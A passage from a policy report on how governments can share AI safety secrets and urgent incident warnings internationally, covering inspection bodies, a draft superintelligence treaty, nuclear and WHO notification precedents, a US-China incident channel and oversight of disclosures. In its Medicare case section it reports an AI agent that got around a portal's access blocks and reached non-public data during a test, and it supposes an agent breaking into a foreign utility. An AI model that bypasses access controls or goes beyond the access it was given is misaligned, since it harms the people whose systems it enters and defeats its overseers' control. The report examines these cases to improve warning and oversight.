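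An AI inspectorate would depend even more on borrowed staff, since few people can test the most advanced models and most of them work for a handful of governments and companies. It could follow UNMOVIC by putting these staff on its own payroll and forbidding them to report to their former employers. Inspected countries will still worry about inspectors' nationality. INFCIRC/153 lets a country reject individual inspectors. The IAEA complained in its May 2025 report that Iran had removed experienced inspectors in a way that undermined its work. Iran replied in its note that it could not fully trust people from the three European states that had sponsored a resolution against it.

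### Existing bodies that could receive AI secrets

No international body has both a mandate to receive secrets about AI and a publicly known system for protecting them. Three bodies are possible starting points.

The network of AI security institutes has the best experts, but it is a forum without a treaty or legal immunity, and it has published no common rules for confidential material. The UK coordinates it, and a report to the network is in effect a report to the nine other members, each with its own secrecy laws. An official who wants to share item A (the conclusion about the dangerous model) through the network needs a separate caveat that all nine accept.

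The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to assess existing research and publish their conclusions. Sending them secret information would make little sense, because they could not cite it and readers could not check it. They could, however, use a declassified version of item A a few months later.

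The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is the closest to a working institution. It has legal immunities, permanent staff and a document classification scheme, and it has handled confidential dealings between governments for decades. However, its AI work is designed for publication. Its incident monitor collects press reports, and companies publish the answers they give under its reporting framework for AI developers. China isn't a member. The OECD could run a confidential incident register if governments gave it the mandate and paid for a secure system, but item B would need much stronger protection than a register would.

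NATO already has secure networks and cleared staff, so it is a plausible channel for warning its members about an attack. But as a military alliance, it could not be a neutral inspector of Chinese laboratories. The World Health Organization's notification rules are another precedent for warnings, but not for storing secrets.

Before sending a file to any of these bodies, an official should find out who can open it, whether member states can demand a copy, which governments the staff come from, and what happens to the file when a member leaves. If the body can't answer in writing, the official should share only information that the UK would be prepared to see published.

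### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would create a new body. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of AI models and monitors AI chips. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist, but the draft's information provisions are still useful because they are more detailed than anything governments have published on AI.

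A Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and its Information Consolidation division would receive what member states find out, including through their intelligence services. The division would have to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and have secure, confidential reporting channels, which whistleblowers could use anonymously.

The treaty's written protections for whistleblowers are strong. The body and the member states could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when "strictly necessary", and an unauthorised disclosure would violate the treaty. Members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, and confidentiality contracts could not stop whistleblowers from reporting. Scher and colleagues added these rules because the IAEA's system doesn't expressly protect informants from their own governments. They also cite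 the IAEA as a precedent for confidentiality and write that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Staff immunity weakens that deterrent, because a national court might first need the agency to waive it.

The treaty's Executive Council can order an inspection if there is credible information about dangerous activity, and the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours. The inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on to the council only what is relevant to the agreement.

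#### Nothing withheld from the United States and China

Article X(4) seriously weakens these protections. It requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and the body "does not filter or withhold" anything from them.

Neither country would stop developing AI on the word of an international secretariat, and each wants to check the raw data itself. An agreement may depend on giving both countries this access to chip registers and camera footage. Such access is also compatible with the rule that inspectors can leave out irrelevant secrets before their report reaches the technical body.

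It works badly for information from anyone else. If the UK sent the Information Consolidation division item E, a report describing a Chinese laboratory, China would receive it and could imprison an informant inside the laboratory before the inspectors had arranged to travel. The draft's commentary says that intelligence services must be confident that the risks to their methods are minimal, and mentions originator control as a model for protecting secrets. But Article X(4) has no exception for an originator that objects, or for a whistleblower's identity. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general one, but an informant shouldn't have to rely on that argument.

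The United States and China would be the council's first two members. Because the council could order an inspection only by consensus, either country could hear the case for inspecting its own laboratories and then block the inspection.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed an agency open to all members, with a 15-seat council that could approve inspections by majority. Developers would report medium-sized training runs in advance. They would hand over the training code but not the data, which the agency's staff could view under supervision, with a log of who had seen what and protection against copying. The agency would keep this information confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would have to give every member enough information to judge whether one had occurred.

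This is a better rule for ordinary cases, since a developer that complies keeps its secrets. But it becomes risky after a violation. If a laboratory has found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, members might learn the method from the same evidence that convinces them a violation occurred.

The simplest way to fix the newer draft would be to let a supplier mark intelligence as a tip. The technical body could use a tip to choose where to inspect, but could not share it with any member, including the United States and China, without the supplier's consent. Those two countries would still receive everything the inspectors found. They might refuse even this. If so, other states should send the body only what they are willing to tell both countries.

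### Three designs for a future AI body

A body can show its members what it has found in roughly three ways. One is to send full reports to all of them, as the OPCW did after Salisbury. This lets members check the reasoning, but it also gives the details to the least careful member and to any member that wants to misuse them.

The body can instead send members only its conclusions. Less can leak, but members have to trust the staff, and a government that dislikes a conclusion can easily dismiss it. This design therefore suits a body with a long record of being right, which a new AI body wouldn't have.

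In the third design, the body's experts travel to AISI in London, where the information already is, watch the model being tested and take home only the result. INFCIRC/153 takes the same approach to sensitive plant designs. The main weakness is that the host could cheat, for example by showing the visitors a different model. AISI could reduce this risk by giving them a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The visitors could compare it with a code the developer had supplied separately. They could also choose which tasks to run, so that AISI couldn't show them only the ones that worked.

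| Item | Full report to all members | Conclusions only | Tests where the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the conclusion | Suitable if the model is already public and the report omits the methods | The usual choice | Useful if members doubt the conclusion |
| B: the tests | Never | The body can confirm that the tests were sound | The only suitable way to examine them |
| E: the allied report | Only with the ally's consent, which is unlikely | An agreed extract, without the source | The body tests the laboratory's model itself |

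For item A, the UK could combine the second and third designs. It would first send the body a short warning. If some members suspected that the UK wanted to damage a foreign developer, three or four experts could come to London and repeat the main tests. At least one expert should come from a country that doubts the finding, because that country's agreement will persuade others more than an ally's would.

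Item B should never enter the body's files. The visiting experts would accept the same caveat as the Canadian visitors, but the UK should also be able to reject individual experts, especially those from governments with large AI programmes, as countries can reject IAEA inspectors. For the most dangerous tasks, it may be safer to show visitors only the model's score and a recording with the key steps removed, even if this convinces fewer of them.

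The UK should not give the body any of item E unless the ally agrees. If it does, the UK could suggest that the body examine a particular model or site, preferably as one of several, so that the request doesn't point to the informant. The body would need some evidence of its own before accusing anyone. If the laboratory's government refused access, the body could report the refusal to its members, as the IAEA did with North Korea, without revealing why it had asked.

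## Sending urgent warnings, including to rival states

An official who took every step in order, from the legal power to the caveat, could spend weeks on one disclosure, and some warnings are useless by then. In November 2026 Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, the gap is only about four days.

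The official doesn't have to skip the checks, because most of the work can be done before there is anything to warn about.

| Step | Before any emergency | Before sending | After sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Get written advice on which power covers a warning without names | Confirm that the facts fit the advice | Find a power for any further material |
| Necessity and proportionality | Draft a short warning for each likely type of incident | Cut what the recipient doesn't need today | Decide whether to send more |
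| Personal data | Leave no space for names in the draft | Check that nobody added any | Release a name if the recipient needs it |
| Supplier's consent | Negotiate a standard clause | Tell the supplier | Discuss objections and correct mistakes |
| Recipient | Keep assessments and night-time phone numbers current | Ask whether anything has changed | Assess others who want the warning |
| Onward disclosure | Agree a caveat | Attach it | Answer requests to share more widely |

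Someone also needs authority to approve a warning at any hour. Preparedness plans like those in clause 34 of ControlAI's draft bill could name that person, and the draft would require an exercise every six months to test the plans.

The official has to remove dangerous details before sending a warning, because nobody can recall it afterwards. If the official is unsure about a detail, it is better to leave it out and send it later if the recipient asks. Only a minister can decide to override a supplier's objection, however late it is.

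A minimum warning covers what happened, what is at risk and what to do. It should also include how sure the sender is and when the next message will come, or the recipient may treat a first impression as settled fact. The sender can address cause and blame later.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

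The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. It covers companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own facilities. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected of the accident's nature, time and exact location. It must then promptly send any information it has that would help those countries limit the damage, such as the likely cause, the amount released, the weather forecast and the protective measures it has taken, and keep this updated. Each state must name a contact point available at all hours.

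The confidentiality rule is the reverse of originator control. Recipients may use the follow-up information without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. A government can't use that exception to keep the initial notification confidential.

The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether it meets the trigger for notification. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments negotiating a comparable AI treaty would also want to exempt military systems, and they would disagree about which incidents matter abroad.

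### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations have firmer deadlines. A country must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of the report reaching national level, and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment if the event may be an international emergency. For most diseases, it asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
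2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require a notification. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require one.

The WHO can use the notification to check the facts and offer help. Unless the country agrees, however, it may not make the information generally available to other members until:

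- it has declared an international emergency;
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the country can't carry them out; or
- the movement of travellers or goods requires immediate international measures.

The World Health Organization has to consult the affected country about its intention to share information. The amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect for most countries in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but largely kept these rules. The United States rejected the amendments.

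The WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. When it asks a country to verify a report, the country must reply within 24 hours, if only to acknowledge the request. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the information it has with other members when the risk is great enough. An AI body would need the same power, since otherwise a government could block a warning by not answering.

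The deadlines are hard to enforce. The WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January. Countries also have a reason to keep quiet. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A country that reports a dangerous AI model might likewise see others ban its developer's products. Keeping the initial report to the WHO confidential helps only until the WHO warns its members.

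### Threats to life

Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, covers warnings based on secret information. An American intelligence agency that acquires "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the victim. The victim doesn't have to be American, and the target can be a building or a business. If it is unclear whether the information meets this threshold, the agency should lean towards warning.

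A senior official can waive the duty if, for example:

- the victim already knows about the threat;
- the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict;
- a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information; or
- there is no reasonable way to deliver it.

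The agency can hide how it knows, for example by delivering the warning anonymously or stating only the threat. Some risk to a source isn't enough for a waiver, because the risk must be undue.

The United States has warned hostile governments too. It privately told Iran of a terrorist threat before Islamic State bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman on 3 January 2024. On 7 March its Moscow embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours, and US officials said they had also warned the Russian authorities. President Putin called such public warnings blackmail. On 22 March gunmen killed about 145 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue. The Washington Post later reported that the Americans had named the venue as a possible target, but the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said the information was too general.

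Neither warning prevented the attack, although in 2017 Putin had thanked President Trump for a tip that Putin said helped stop a bombing in St Petersburg. A rival may ignore a warning because it distrusts the sender, so the warning should include a fact the rival can check or a step it can take without trusting anyone.

The directive would cover an AI system that was about to switch off life support in a hospital, but not data theft on any scale or a general finding that a model has become dangerous.

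### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

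The harm was small, but the case is unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament, in enough detail to roughly measure each delay.

| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
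| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| News reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs. It said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but the health regulations' deadlines would have given the company about three days for it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

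The notice was a reasonable minimum warning. In it, OpenAI described how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42am to an inbox for security tips from the public, labelled as a "security vulnerability". Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

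Officials' first statements also needed revising. In September Marles described the agent's contact with three other public websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

#### The missing duties

Australian law apparently didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to report such incidents. Both said they would welcome a reporting law. California's incident law probably didn't require a report either, because nobody was hurt, and any report under it would have gone to California's government.

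The US government would also have had no duty to warn Australia if it had learned of the breach in August. No treaty like the nuclear convention required a warning, and the American duty to warn didn't apply because nobody's life was in danger. The health regulations' four questions, adapted to AI, would have covered the case, because an agent breaking into a government site was unusual and the incident had already crossed a border.

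If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have learned of the intrusion about four weeks earlier, but the 54 days before discovery would have been no shorter. Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems should have detected the intrusion, and promised that the investigation would examine why they had not (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). A reporting rule also would not have ensured that officials read their email. For that, Australia needed a round-the-clock contact point that foreign companies knew about.

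On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Albanese described mandatory reporting as one of the recommendations, but *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes more cautious wording, which recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and HeadTopics reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report on time. The length of the deadline was still unclear. Under such a law, the government would receive the reports but would still have to decide whether to warn New Zealand.

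#### How many countries are ready

Few governments seem ready to exchange such warnings routinely. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose project leaders were from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fourteen had "relatively stable" arrangements for taking part in international bodies and aligning standards. Only seven had such arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and near misses.

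These numbers are rough because the assessment can't count secret channels, such as those within the Five Eyes, and combines notification, case sharing and exercises into one indicator. It therefore doesn't show how many countries could send a warning overnight. But the gap between attending meetings and exchanging alerts fits what happened in Australia, which belongs to both the Five Eyes and the network of AI institutes. The conference's report suggests learning from exercises such as Polaris II, in which the WHO and several countries rehearsed a disease outbreak in April 2026. An AI exercise could similarly rehearse what to do when a warning is emailed to the wrong inbox.

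### The channel between the United States and China

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, each government announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side, and they are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese wrote "AI". Both governments said only that they had agreed to establish the channel, so it may not be open yet.

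The statements don't define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold produces many alerts about trivial events, but it gives both sides practice and makes a message about a real emergency less alarming.

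Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might learn from Beijing about a break-in by an American AI agent.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the US and China alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

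Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Neither account mentions progress on the incident channel.

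The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union ran from 1988, are a more complete design. Staff on duty day and night exchanged notifications in agreed formats, and this routine traffic kept the lines working. A telephone used only in a crisis is less reliable. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

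### Whether to warn a rival

A government has the strongest case for warning a rival when a system from its own country has caused the accident. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators see an intrusion from American servers, using techniques that state hackers also use, and may have only hours to decide whether it is the start of an attack. The American government could explain that a company's test has gone wrong, list the internet addresses the agent used, and promise that the traffic will stop by a certain time. China can check whether the traffic stops, but not whether the intrusion was an accident. A government could send the same message to cover a deliberate attack, so the explanation would lose credibility if accidents became frequent.

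A state also gives up little by sending this kind of warning. China would probably have traced the servers eventually, and the US loses less by admitting an accident than by letting China guess.

Warnings about a new capability are harder. If the UK told China that a model can attack a particular industrial controller, Chinese hackers could look for the same weakness before British factories had fixed it. China would also learn what British testers can find, and what models its own developers may be trying to match can do. If the finding came from inside a Chinese laboratory, a warning could expose the informant. Warning China is also politically difficult, because Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with it.

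On the other side, Chinese hospitals run much of the same software as British ones, and an AI-driven attack that starts in one country can spread to the other. Criminals will probably get comparable open models within months anyway. The UK can often avoid the dilemma by reporting the weakness to the software's maker, whose update then protects both Chinese and British customers without anyone having to send Beijing a description of the attack. The update gives skilled hackers a clue about the weakness, but every customer can install it.

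A direct message makes most sense if there is no update, or if an attack is already under way. It should contain defensive steps and little else. A government that withheld even those steps from a rival would be accepting deaths in the rival's hospitals to protect an advantage that may last six months.

### What part of item A could go within a day

Suppose AISI's testers conclude at 4pm on Monday that a model can break into ordinary hospital networks without human help (item A in the invented file). AISI's agreement with the developer contains the standard clause suggested earlier, so AISI must wait 24 hours before naming the model to allies. It can immediately send them a warning that doesn't identify the model.

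A second tester checks the logs while the duty officer shows the draft to the developer and informs the US government, because the model is American. By 8pm the officer can send allies a warning without the model's name. The full warning can follow at about 4pm on Tuesday:

> AISI has found that [model and version] can break into ordinary hospital networks without human help. We know of no attacks. Hospitals that use the model should cut off its access to internal systems today. All hospitals should install outstanding updates to their remote-access software. We are moderately confident in this finding because only one team has run the tests, with the model's safeguards switched off. Another team is repeating them. We will write again by noon on Wednesday. The contact is the AISI duty officer, [telephone and email].

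For Canada, the official would put the caveat drafted earlier above this text. The official can send the number of attempts and the repeat test results on Wednesday, and the ally's experts can visit London the week after to see the tests in item B.

China could receive a shorter message on Monday evening, perhaps through CNCERT, its national computer emergency team, since the American channel isn't open to Britain:

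> British testers have found that some AI systems can break into ordinary hospital networks without human help. We know of no such attacks. Hospitals should install outstanding updates to their remote-access software and separate medical devices from systems that connect to the internet. Please tell the contact below if you see such an attack. We will tell you if we learn of one that affects China.

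This message leaves out the model, its developer, the test conditions and the level of confidence because those details would help a rival work out how good British testing is. If the model were Chinese, the UK should name it from the start, because its developer could fix it. If the model had already attacked a hospital in China, the UK should add the addresses the attack came from and the signs that let defenders recognise it.

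## Recording disclosures and having them reviewed

A reviewer can judge a decision to share information only if someone wrote down the reasons at the time. When AISI's duty officer warns Canada on a Monday night, most of the decisions are made by telephone. A year later, someone may ask why the warning named the model, or why Japan didn't get it too. By then the duty officer may have changed jobs, and nobody will remember the calls reliably.

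Canada's law on sharing information between federal institutions is a good starting point. The sender must record what it disclosed, to whom and when, who authorised the disclosure, and why it concluded that the disclosure was lawful, including the information it relied on. The recipient must keep a matching record that also says whether it destroyed or returned any personal information. Both must send copies to an independent reviewer within 30 days after the end of each year.

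For a disclosure abroad, the record should contain:

- an exact copy of what the official sent, and a note of what the official left out;
- the source of the information and any conditions the supplier set;
- the legal power, and the data protection condition if the information identifies anyone;
- the reasons, including why a less intrusive option wouldn't have worked;
- the assessment of the recipient, with its date;
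- the caveat, and the recipient's acceptance of it;
- the approver's name and the time of approval;
- the date for review, and who is responsible for it.

Officials should also record refusals. Otherwise a reviewer will find only the disclosures that went wrong, never the warnings that someone should have sent.

A central log of these decisions would be very useful to a spy, so the whistleblower's name and the text of the allied report should stay in separate, better protected files. The log should give only the reference numbers of those files.

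The table shows a completed record for the invented file, with Canada as the recipient. It assumes that the computing provider volunteered its register and agreed to the disclosure, that one of the three relevant customers is active in Canada, and that Canadian police have evidence that this customer is about to attack a hospital. The ally behind item E hasn't replied yet.

| Item and source | Legal power | Outcome | Ground | Recipient and caveat | Review |
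|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: conclusion (AISI's tests) | Executive power; standard clause in the developer's agreement | Sent, with the model's name | Hospitals can't act without the name | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which can warn hospitals; TLP:AMBER, for protection only | When the repeat tests finish; caveat ends 1 June 2027 |
| B: tests (AISI, a contractor, the developer) | Executive power, with the suppliers' consent | No copy sent; three experts see selected tasks in London | A visit is enough to check the finding, and a copy could help attackers | Named experts, none about to join a developer; TLP:RED, no use in building models | After the visit, then yearly |
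| C: register (computing provider) | Executive power, with the provider's consent; Part 3 of the Data Protection Act, special circumstances | 1 entry sent; 3,999 withheld | Specific evidence about one customer; Canada doesn't need the others | Canadian police; only to stop the attack, then delete | In 30 days, to confirm deletion |
| D: statement (whistleblower) | Executive power, with the whistleblower's agreement | Statement withheld; one reworded fact sent | The original would identify someone in a team of 12 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security; no enquiries to the developer | Before any further use |
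| E: report (allied service, through MI6) | Intelligence Services Act 1994, if the ally agrees | Withheld; release request sent | No consent, and no independent evidence yet | Not yet assessed for this item | When the ally replies |

The shorter message to China would have its own record, because the recipient, the content and the reasons are different.

### Who checks, and what their figures show

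#### The United Kingdom

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, currently the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson, oversees the use of covert powers by about 600 public authorities. His office, IPCO, also checks compliance with the Principles on detainees held abroad.

In 2024, officials asked ministers to approve nine cases despite a real risk of torture, unlawful killing or extraordinary rendition, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). There were three such requests in 2023. The increase is not necessarily alarming, because a single terrorist plot can produce several requests, and some may involve contact meant to make a detainee safer. The figures don't show how many requests ministers approved. IPCO reviews how officials prepared each case, but not the minister's decision.

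The intelligence agencies' errors of all kinds rose from 222 to 333. MI5's use of bulk personal datasets and GCHQ's bulk interception and hacking account for 107 of the 111 additional errors. IPCO attributes most of the MI5 errors to typing mistakes that a stricter audit had caught, and the GCHQ increase to better reporting. An agency that stopped auditing itself would report fewer errors, so the total is a poor measure of whether the agencies are becoming more careless.

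The figures on foreign partners are also slightly inconsistent. IPCO describes four cases in which officials misapplied the Principles, three of them at MI5, and judged all four to be minor. Its table of errors is supposed to include such cases but shows none for MI5. In a separate case, the Ministry of Defence assessed the risk from the foreign authority it was dealing with instead of the one holding the detainee. A reviewer could discover that mistake only by reading the assessment.

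None of the errors in 2024 met the legal definition of a serious error, which requires significant harm or prejudice to a person. Four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). That count covers every power IPCO oversees, so it doesn't measure foreign sharing.

IPCO learns of most errors from the authorities themselves, so it depends on their honesty. In July 2026 it published its *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, which examined how MI5 came to give false evidence to two courts in a case about one of its agents. The case is a reason to verify MI5's error reports on other subjects, including foreign sharing.

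#### Canada and the Netherlands

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine the national security work of any federal department and see almost everything except Cabinet secrets. For 2022 it counted 173 disclosures between federal institutions under the information-sharing Act. It could give an exact number because both the disclosing and receiving institutions must send it their records.

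The law doesn't require matching records for disclosures abroad. NSIRA reviews each year whether departments follow the Canadian rules on mistreatment by foreign governments. For 2020, it found that no department had referred a case to its most senior official for a decision. This could mean the departments shared cautiously, or that staff rated the risks too low to need referral. NSIRA has criticised departments for assessing foreign countries inconsistently, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

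The Dutch committee's 2021 study of disclosures to higher-risk partners is more informative in that it gives both the number of disclosures and the number of failures, so a reader can calculate a failure rate. But it covered only six foreign services over six months.

None of these figures gives the total number of disclosures to foreign governments or the number that did any good. They can show that a reviewer is checking disclosures and what kinds of mistakes it finds, but not whether one country shares more safely than another.

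### Each reviewer sees one end

If the UK sends Canada a customer's name, IPCO may be able to check why a British agency sent it, and NSIRA may be able to check what Canadian police did with it. Neither can normally read both files, so IPCO might approve a well-reasoned disclosure without learning that Canada ignored the caveat, and NSIRA might see a lawful arrest without learning that British officials doubted the evidence. In the Arar case, mistakes by the sender were followed by harm in another country.

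Originator control makes this worse, because an agency may treat its own reviewer as a third party and refuse to show it a partner's report. British law gives the Commissioner strong powers to demand documents, but IPCO has no formal remit over the confidential or legally privileged material that GCHQ receives from foreign partners. GCHQ voluntarily refers such material to a judge, and the Commissioner has asked the government to put the practice into law.

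Public authorities can resist even the formal powers. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO some documents that officials had cited in applications to act abroad, saying they were outside its remit. This was the first such refusal by any public authority. His successor released the documents in September, after a formal demand.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has weaker access. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets ministers withhold information supplied by a foreign government if that government doesn't consent to sharing it with the committee. The committee might therefore never see item E, even when investigating whether the UK had misused it.

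The UK Government told the committee it was confident that the Principles, ministers and IPCO manage the risks of working with foreign partners, but it was referring to the intelligence agencies. The Principles don't bind AISI's department, and no specialist reviewer has a clear duty to examine how AISI shares items A and B. For item C, the data protection regulator could investigate only how officials handled the personal data.

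### The German judgment of 2020

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in May 2020. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them working abroad, had challenged a law that let the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) intercept foreigners' communications outside Germany. The government argued that the constitution's protection of private communications didn't cover foreigners abroad. The court held that it did, because the constitution binds German authorities wherever they act.

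It accepted that the BND could carry out such surveillance and cooperate with foreign services, but found the legal limits inadequate. Before sharing information about individuals, the BND would have to check that the recipient would respect human rights and basic data protection. The law would also have to require a record of each transfer and its legal basis.

The court was especially concerned about automated cooperation. Foreign partners gave the BND search terms, such as telephone numbers, and the BND searched its own intercepts for them and passed on the matches. The court required the BND to check the search terms and the matches, and to protect journalists and lawyers in particular. Without these checks, a partner could use the BND for surveillance that German law wouldn't let the BND carry out for itself.

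Because people under secret surveillance can rarely go to court, the judges required two kinds of independent oversight to compensate. One was a court-like body whose decisions bind the BND, and the other was a body that can inspect any part of the surveillance on its own initiative. Both needed access to all the relevant documents, and enough money and expert staff.

The BND couldn't use the third-party rule to keep partners' material from these bodies. The court kept the rule but required Germany to organise oversight so that the reviewers would no longer count as third parties, through strict secrecy within the bodies and the terms the BND agrees with its partners. In 2016, by contrast, the same court had let the government withhold a list of American search terms from a parliamentary inquiry. Parliamentarians were third parties under the agreement with the United States, and the court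 accepted that showing them the list could damage cooperation.

The German parliament passed a new law in 2021, and an Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. Six experienced federal judges make the council's binding decisions, and a separate part of it carries out inspections.

The judgment is the best available answer to the excuse that a partner's secrecy prevents review. But a German court can't force an American agency to accept a German reviewer, and the agency can respond by sending less information. The Control Council also still sees only the German side of the exchange.

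Other governments could adopt the main idea by changing their caveats. The caveat drafted earlier for item A lets the Canadian centre share the warning with organisations that need it for protection. NSIRA wouldn't be covered, but adding one sentence would fix this: "Nothing in these terms prevents the Centre from showing this warning to its independent review body." The UK should ask its allies for the same sentence when it accepts a report like item E.

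### Cooperation between reviewers

Oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland tried to review both sides of the data exchanges between their countries. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data about suspected foreign fighters, such as people who had left to join Islamic State. In a 2018 joint statement, they said they had been able to compare methods and general findings, but secrecy laws stopped them from discussing classified details, even when their countries' services had already exchanged the same data. They proposed relaxing secrecy between reviewers in such cases.

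The UK later joined their group, which met in Belgium and Sweden in 2024. The Five Eyes reviewers have their own council, which met in Australia that November. IPCO describes this work as sharing expertise and good practice. It can help inspectors learn where to look, but it doesn't involve jointly inspecting particular disclosures.

As a modest next step, both governments could record each disclosure under the same reference number. IPCO could then ask NSIRA, for example, whether Canada's record of disclosure 114 has the same caveat and whether Canada passed the information on. NSIRA could answer yes or no without revealing the contents. These checks could reveal a lost caveat before it led to harm, but both countries might need to change their laws to allow even this limited exchange.

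### What the ASI Security Bill leaves out

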